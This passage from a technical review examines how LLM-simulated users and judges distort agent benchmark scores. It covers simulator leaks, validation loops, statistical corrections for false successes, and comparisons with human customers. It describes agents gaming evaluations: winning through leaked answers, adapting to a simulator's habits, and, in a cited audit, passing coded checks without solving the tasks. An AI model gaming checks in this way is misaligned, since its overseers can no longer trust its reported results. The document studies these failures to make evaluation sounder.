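The strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. For six of them, 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved values such as the time of the call, which a model can't determine without running the code. In one password check, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. But even if every such failure counted as a success, GPT-5.4 would be right on only about 42% of these calls, up from 19%.

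Reasoning before answering hardly helped, raising the best overall score from 42.3% to 43.5%. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,230 examples, and it reached 45.3%, which is impressive for its size. But it beat the best reasoning model by only seven calls out of 400, and it got only 2% of calls with five changes right. Their proposed remedy also includes giving the simulator the full state and the code, but all seven models had both, so the comparison can't show how much this reduces errors.

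These simulators had no secret to keep, so the results say nothing about leaks.

### Stronger models and early disclosure

Newer comparisons don't support a general rule that stronger models leak less, even though Tajwar and colleagues say they never saw GPT-4o give an answer away.

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each conversation against criteria drawn from the customer's instructions. A conversation counted as faithful only if the customer met all of them:

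| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Faithful conversations | Faithful conversations, telecom only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 32.5% |

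The first two columns of figures are averages over four domains. GPT-5.4-mini was less faithful overall than the older GPT-4.1-mini. In telecom, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its instructions twice as often as GPT-4.1-mini, though Sonnet is the more capable model. Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode because of a limitation in the test software, and it might do better with reasoning turned on.

The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. The table combines this with other faults, so it doesn't rank the models on early disclosure alone. When Jain and Sandhu scored early disclosure separately, its correlation with the other faults was only 0.07 across the seven models. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but there is no sign here that a model that otherwise follows its script well is also good at waiting for a question.

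The problem can't be detected from the agent's success rate either. Early disclosure lowered the rate by only about four percentage points on average, and the direction of the change varied between models and domains. In successful attempts, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call. Overall, 24.4% of the successes came from conversations in which the customer had broken its instructions.

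In AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues also changed the model that simulated the user. The same GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5, so the scores didn't follow the order of the models' capability. Chance alone could move a score on 516 tasks by about two points, so these differences may not be real. The short lists of answers probably help explain why the scores differ by much less than the 15 points in Jain and Sandhu's comparison. Chen and colleagues didn't count leaks for each user model.

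*J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, shows a clearer difference between simulators. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested three models as the customer, each with three agents, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. Critical errors occurred in 18% to 24% of conversations with GLM-5.2 as the customer, 34% to 50% with Qwen3.5-397B and 42% to 52% with the older Qwen3-235B. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B scored about equally well as agents, so a model that does well as the agent may still do poorly as the customer. The published rates don't separate early disclosure from other errors.

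Yano and colleagues also found an easier improvement than changing the model. Giving the customer its general guidelines in English instead of Japanese cut the failures it caused in the retail tasks by about half for all five agents they tested. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, these failures fell from 36 to 12 in 342 attempts. Most of the original failures happened because the customer ended the conversation too soon.

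A larger simulator isn't reliably better for training an agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training a small Qwen agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b simulating the customer. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with. The agent trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the other agent when gpt-oss-20b played the customer, and 8.8 points lower when gpt-oss-120b did. These were single training runs tested on 34 tasks, but the pattern fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that an agent can adapt to one simulator's habits.

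### Checking replies and rerunning conversations

A designer can also have other model calls correct the simulator during the conversation. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Conversation to Query Execution* for EHR-ChatQA, a test in which an agent answers questions from a database of hospital records. The simulated user starts with a vague question and reveals the details gradually. It never sees the database or the correct answer, so it can't leak either.

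Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user. Before the agent sees a reply, another model call checks it against the user's instructions. If the reply fails, a further call rewrites it and explains the problem, and the check runs again. After the conversation, a validator based on Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the whole record together with the correct database query. If it finds that the user broke the rules, the software discards the conversation and runs it again, whether the agent succeeded or failed. The validator's explanation is added to the prompts for the next run so that the checks can catch the same mistake.

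The reasons for reruns were:

| User error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Left out a required condition | 41.8% |
| Ended the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Did something outside the instructions | 15.6% |
| Broke the style rules, for example by sounding like an AI assistant or revealing all goals at once | 15.4% |
| Other, including leaked knowledge and wrong confirmations | 7.7% |

Most of these errors would probably hurt the agent. Leaks fall within the last two rows, so they make up at most 23% of the total and probably much less. The percentages cover only the errors the validator caught after the reply-by-reply check had removed others. Lee and colleagues don't report how many conversations needed a rerun, so readers can't calculate a leak rate from the table.

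They also warn that correcting one error can introduce another, because current models struggle to follow many instructions at once. For example, a simulated user might hinder the agent by leaving out a condition, then, after correction, wrongly help it by stating all the conditions in one message.

Lee and colleagues checked the validator by hand on 100 random conversations. It had wrongly rejected 10% and missed a user error in 9%, though they considered none of the missed errors serious. Many of the wrong rejections happened because the validator had the correct query and the user didn't. For example, a user who asked about "hypertension" in general could fail the check because the query required specific diagnosis codes.

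According to Lee and colleagues, wrong rejections only cause a rerun and don't affect the agent's score. That holds only if the validator rejects valid successes and valid failures equally often. If *p* is the agent's true success rate, and the validator accepts a share *a*_s of valid successes and *a*_f of valid failures, the measured rate is

*pa*_s / (*pa*_s + (1 − *p*)*a*_f).

Suppose *p* is 50% and the validator accepts 95% of the successes but only 85% of the failures. It then wrongly rejects 10% overall, as in the hand check, and the measured success rate rises to 52.8%. This bias is plausible because a vague user request can both lead the agent to the wrong query and look like a user error. Lee and colleagues could test for it by comparing the success rates of wrongly rejected and accepted conversations.

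The loop is at least cheap. The simulated user and the validator together cost less than one cent per task.

### Environments written as programs

A language model can also write the environment once, as a program, instead of improvising every reply. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) produced 191 environments this way in *EnvScaler*, and Liu and colleagues later drew their test calls from these environments. A model reads existing task collections and infers what kind of system each task needs. It then plans the data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python class whose attributes hold the state and whose methods are the tools. The environments have about 19 tools each on average.

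Two more models test the program. One sends it calls, including deliberately faulty ones such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other judges whether the program behaved correctly, based on the source code, the reply and the change in the data. Song and colleagues keep the environment if at least 85% of 100 calls pass.

A model also writes the tasks and their success signals. It breaks each task into a checklist and, for each item, writes a small function that inspects the final state and returns true or false. The agent's reward is the share of functions that return true. The agent can solve the task by any route that leads to the right state.

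The main gain from keeping state in code is that it no longer depends on a model's memory or output. One of Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function for it, so the coded phone stayed in airplane mode. If a model had also simulated the phone, it might have treated airplane mode as off. Memphis keeps time and money in code for the same reason.

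However, errors in the code are the same in every attempt, so an agent in training can learn to exploit them reliably. The 85% threshold allows an environment to stay in use after failing 15 of its 100 test calls. The success functions can also have gaps, such as checking only that the agent canceled the right order, which lets an agent that cancels every order pass. AppWorld's tests also check for unexpected changes, but the researchers built the AppWorld-UL tasks by hand, spending about six hours on each modification.

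Liu and colleagues replaced the larger models in this process with their small trained model, and 204 environments passed instead of 191. They present this as a higher yield, but more environments could also pass because the models testing them are less strict. They acknowledge that the evaluation is partly circular, because the quality filter resembles the model's training data.

Other systems restrict the program further to make it easier to check. *AutoWebWorld*, described in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), represents a website as a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with defined steps between them. A program can then list and verify the possible paths through the site, which works for a booking form but not for open-ended conversation.

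Song and colleagues' tasks come in two versions, one of which reintroduces a simulator. In the version without one, the agent gets the full instructions at once and works only with the program. In the conversational version, a language model plays a user who reveals the details gradually and decides when the conversation is over. Three of the four models tested on 50 scenarios scored higher in the conversational version, even though it should be harder. Qwen3-4B without reasoning gained the most, rising from 37.5 to 46.1 points out of 100. The simulated user may have helped by pointing out unfinished work, or the agent may have found the task easier in small pieces. Song and colleagues used only the version without a simulated user for reinforcement learning.

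## Why success-rate comparisons keep part of the error

Judges, restricted replies and stronger simulators all leave some errors in place. Comparing agents on the same simulator cancels out these errors only if they occur equally often with every agent.

### How two kinds of error combine

Let *T* be an agent's true success rate, the share of attempts it solves under the rules. Let *a* be the chance that a true failure counts as a success, and *b* the chance that a true success counts as a failure. The observed success rate *S* then consists of the true successes that survive and the true failures that slip through:

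*S* = *T*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *T*)*a*.

Suppose an agent truly solves 60% of its tasks, *a* is 5% and *b* is 10%. In every 100 attempts, its observed successes are 54 of its 60 true successes plus 2 of its 40 failures, so its observed success rate is 56%.

The same equation applies to scores from an LLM judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to show that the direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. The two errors cancel when *T* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 33% in this example. The observed rate is too high for weaker agents, whose *T* is below that point, and too low for stronger agents, whose *T* is above it.

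If two agents have the same *a* and *b*, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*T*₁ − *T*₂)(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* at 5% and *b* at 10%, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5. The better agent still scores higher, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting it with the same confidence takes about 1.4 times as many attempts (1/0.85²).

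### When the worse agent comes out ahead

The order can flip if *a* differs between the agents. Suppose the first agent truly solves 50% of its tasks and the second 52%, and there are no false failures. If *a* is 6% for the first agent and 1% for the second, their observed rates are

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.06 = 53.0% and 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.01 = 52.5%.

The first agent now appears slightly better, and running more attempts doesn't correct the order. About 4,800 attempts per agent would reduce the random error in the gap to plus or minus 2 points, and further attempts would only make the wrong order look more certain.

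Some scores magnify the error. Besides the average success rate, Tajwar and colleagues report the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in four attempts. A task that the agent can't solve still has a 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴ chance of counting as solved, where *a* is the chance of a false success on each attempt. If *a* is 2%, that chance is 7.8%.

Small gaps like this occur in practice. In one PAPRIKA experiment on twenty questions, two ways of choosing the training tasks differed by 1.4% in average success and 3.3% in success within four attempts. The two agents had similar training, so their values of *a* were probably close, but the audit didn't break down successes by agent.

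### Why the error rates differ between agents

Persistence alone can produce a large difference in *a*, even when neither agent tries to manipulate the simulator. Suppose a simulator gives away the answer in 0.3% of its replies, independently each time, and the agent always uses it. An agent that keeps asking for 20 turns receives the answer in 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8%, of the attempts it would otherwise have failed. An agent that gives up after five turns receives it in 1.5%.

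An agent's phrasing also matters. Describing an object at length gives an error-prone simulator more chances to mistake the description for a guess, and announcing the last question may prompt the simulator to reveal the answer. Phrasing can also change *b*, for example if an agent tends to write "a glove" where a strict judge accepts only "gloves".

Agents also reach different situations, so they encounter different simulator errors. In the software tests by Liu and colleagues, the best simulators were right on 81% of calls that made one change but 30% of calls that made three. If an agent makes three changes in separate calls, and the errors are independent, the simulator gets all three right about 53% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent that makes the same changes in one call. The bound on score error in Memphis likewise depends on how often the agent being tested encounters each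 error.

Comparisons of an agent before and after training are especially suspect. If the agent trained against the simulator that tests it, training may have reinforced phrasing that got extra help from the simulator, as happened in *ArCHer*. The two versions would then have different values of *a*, and part of the apparent improvement would be false.

### What an audit of successes measures

The PAPRIKA audit, which found three false successes among 200, didn't measure *a*. It measured the share of recorded successes that are false, which is

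*π* = (1 − *T*)*a* / *S*.

*a* and *π* have different denominators, since *a* is a share of true failures and *π* is a share of recorded successes. If an agent's observed success rate is 60% and *π* is 1.5%, then 0.9 percentage points of it are false successes and the earned rate is 59.1%. Over the audit's 95% interval for *π*, the earned rate runs from 57.4% to 59.7%. This calculation ignores false failures.

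The corresponding value of *a* is 0.9/40.9, or 2.2%, with a range of about 0.7% to 6.1% over the interval. That range includes both values in the example where the order flipped, so a single audit of this size is not enough to rule out either.

An audit's result also can't be carried over to an agent of a different strength. With *a* fixed at 2.2% and no false failures, *π* changes greatly with the true success rate:

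| True success rate | Observed success rate | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2% |

A weak agent has many failures that can turn into false successes and few true successes to dilute them. An audit that pools easy and hard tasks can therefore report a low rate of false successes even when they make up a sizable share of the successes on the hard tasks.

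The number of successes to audit depends on the precision needed. To estimate *π* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence takes about

*n* = 1.96² × *π*(1 − *π*) / *E*²

successes. For a share of 1.5% and a margin of half a percentage point, this comes to about 2,300, more than eleven times the size of the PAPRIKA audit.

Detecting a large difference in how often two agents' successes are false takes fewer audited successes. In the example with the flipped order, 5.7% of the first agent's successes are false and 0.9% of the second's. Auditing 200 successes from each would find about 11 and 2 false ones, which is usually enough to detect the difference. But the corrected gap in success rates would still be uncertain by about ±1.8 points, almost as much as the true gap of 2 points. That uncertainty doesn't include the random error in the success rates themselves.

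### Correcting the observed rate

If *a* and *b* are known, solving the first equation for *T* recovers the true rate:

*T* = (*S* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, applied to the whole success rate instead of a judge's rejections. For the agent with an observed success rate of 56%, it gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85, or 60%.

The correction is only as accurate as the values used in it. If *a* is somewhere between 0.7% and 6.1%, the agent observed at 53.0%, with no false failures, could have a true rate anywhere from 52.7% down to 49.9%. The other agent's true rate of 52% falls within that range, so the correction wouldn't settle which agent is better.

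Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide a way to include this uncertainty. People label a sample of attempts, and comparing their labels with the recorded verdicts gives estimates of *a* and *b*. If the sample contains *m*₀ true failures and *m*₁ true successes, and the test itself has *n* attempts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*S*(1 − *S*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *T*²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *a* − *b*)².

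The first term in the brackets comes from the test and the other two from the labeled sample. Suppose the observed rate is 60%, both error rates are measured at 5%, and the sample contains 100 true failures and 100 true successes. With 1,000 test attempts, the corrected rate is 61.1%, plus or minus about 4.8 points. Even with unlimited test attempts, the margin would still be about 3.4 points, because the error rates would still be estimated from the same labeled sample.

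They tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and they estimated its error rates from the human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models tested. With several judges, the uncorrected verdicts could also rank the models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the one from human votes. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to separate models of similar quality.

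A judge that errs equally often in both directions has to be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected scores can be more precise than a count of the human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier test. A team that can have people read 200 attempts may learn as much from those as from corrected judge scores on thousands.

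The method assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in the labeled sample and in the test, although the true success rates may differ. That assumption is reasonable when one judge reads similar answers. But in a simulated environment, the errors arise during the conversation and depend on what the agent does, so labels from one agent's attempts can't correct another agent's score. Each agent needs its own labeled sample, which has to include recorded failures as well as successes, because otherwise *b* can't be estimated.

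### The same agent with real customers

A more direct way to check a simulated user is to replace it with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

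Success-rate comparisons keep part of the error because simulated customers behave differently from human ones. In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also tended to give more information at the start.

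The difference of up to 14 points isn't all false success. A simulated customer who volunteers details before the agent asks breaks τ-bench's rules, but one who writes clearly makes the task easier without breaking any. The true success rate *T* depends on who the users are, so a simulator can follow every rule and still give a poor estimate of how the agent would do with real users.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide such differences. The researchers first ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks with the simulated customer was therefore 50%. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%, but at individual difficulty levels the two rates differed by 15.1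 points on average. The agent's success rate with these participants was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator and 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five.

Part of this mismatch comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that truly succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. This can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% in the middle of the range, although with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could have had a large effect.

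The agent's success rate also depended on which people it talked to. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the simulator made a smaller difference. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

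Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, and the simulator caused 40.0% of the failures in its conversations. Whether these count as false failures depends on the purpose of the test. An attempt is invalid if the simulator doesn't follow its script, but real customers misread instructions and leave things out, and a company choosing an agent would want to know how the agent handles that.

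τ-bench's database check isn't a perfect measure of the truth either. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed, but in no more than 67% of those it had passed. If the customers' opinions were the truth, the factor 1 − *a* − *b* would be about zero, and the coded score would contain almost no information about them. But the customers couldn't see the database, so they may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order. Some may also have counted a correct refusal as a failure. The coded check measures whether the agent followed the company's rules, which is a different question from whether the customer was satisfied.

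Both studies show that simulated success rates can be wrong by 10 points or more. Because each had people talk to only one agent, neither shows whether a simulator ranks agents in the wrong order. To test that, people would have to do the same tasks with at least two agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This could confirm a large lead. To confirm a 2-point lead, people would need to hold thousands of conversations, which would remove most of the savings from using a simulator.

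### Removing the failures the customer caused

Researchers can also try to take the customer's mistakes out of the score. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tried this with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study and with new simulated ones, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled the agent, the user or the environment as the main cause of each failed attempt. In one simulated failure, the customer approved a change to a speaker order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the change.

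The adjusted success rate leaves out failures caused by the user or the environment:

adjusted rate = *n*_S / (*n*_S + *n*_A),

where *n*_S is the number of successes and *n*_A the number of failures caused by the agent. The table compares people with three simulators that had only the standard instructions:

| Customer | Success rate | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
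| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53% |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, the adjustment narrows the gap with people from 9 points to 6. With Llama, the gap stays at just over 20 points. The Gemini result appears to change most, from much too hard to too easy, but the unadjusted success rate of 40% is doubtful. That rate and its interval are identical to Llama's, yet the paper counts only 212 cases in which an attempt with Gemini and the matching human attempt both failed, compared with 347 for Llama and 196 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A count of 212 fits a success rate near 70% much better. The 40% may be a misprint, in which case the adjustment changed the Gemini result far less than it seems.

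The adjustment recovers the true rate only if there are no false successes and the user's and environment's faults are equally likely to spoil attempts the agent would have won and attempts it would have lost. If faults are more common on hard tasks, removing the spoiled attempts leaves an easier set of tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that each adjusted rate also covers a different set of attempts, because each simulator makes different mistakes.

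For environment hacking, the larger gap is that the reviewer read only the failures. Suppose 100 attempts include 60 recorded successes, 30 failures caused by the agent and 10 caused by the customer. Excluding the customer's failures gives an adjusted rate of 60/90, or 66.7%. If three of the successes were due to leaks, the rate should be 57/90, or 63.3%. An adjustment that examines only failures can raise a score but never lower it, so successes due to leaks still count in full.

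Kantharuban and Mueller developed CUE, a method that aims to make simulated customers more realistic by giving them instructions based on behavior in real conversations. With these instructions, the agent's success rate was 73% with Gemini as the customer and 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 61% with human customers. More humanlike behavior didn't reliably bring the success rate closer to the human one. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-5-mini to be less polite and reveal information gradually. Some of its habits became more human, but on the 50 tasks tested, success rates with it moved further from those with people.

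### Is environment hacking impossible to prevent?

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that this kind of hacking is "impossible to fully mitigate". There is good reason to agree, because no filter can list every wording of a leak in free conversation, and a simulator with the answer in its prompt can always leak it. Judges also miss some of these leaks.

It can also be hard to tell a hint from a leak. Camagüey is known for its large clay jars. A simulator that mentions them in guess my city has followed its instruction to give useful clues and hasn't named the city, but an agent that knows about the jars can identify the city from that clue alone. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether the agent earned that win. A stricter rule could prohibit such clues, but it would have to specify which clues reveal too much, for example whether the simulator may still mention the city's colonial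 architecture.

These reasons don't apply to every task, however. A simulator can leak the answer explicitly only if it has the answer and can state it. EHR-ChatQA doesn't give the simulator the answer, and PAPRIKA's twenty questions limits the simulator's replies to a short list. A simulator also can't declare a false success when a program decides the outcome, as in PAPRIKA's six coded groups of tasks.

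Coded checks can also be exploited. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which a program checks the agent's result. Three leading models, told to look for shortcuts, found ways to pass the check without solving the task in 409 of the 1,860 (22%). Because the models were prompted to cheat, this figure measures how many checks an agent could exploit, not how often agents do so unprompted.

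The greater drawback is the loss of realism, because some tasks, such as PAPRIKA's murder mysteries, need open conversation with a simulator that is given the answer. The claim by Tajwar and colleagues holds for these tasks, but it is too strong for tasks where the simulator works without the answer or where a short list of replies is enough.

Agents can be compared despite simulator errors if the difference in their errors is small next to the difference in their ability. Suppose two agents each solve about half their tasks, there are no false failures, and *a* lies between 0.7% and 6.1% for both, the range derived from the PAPRIKA audit. Differences in *a* could then shift the gap between their success rates by at most 0.5 × (6.1 − 0.7), or 2.7 points. The simulator could therefore account for all of a 2-point lead, but not a 10-point one.
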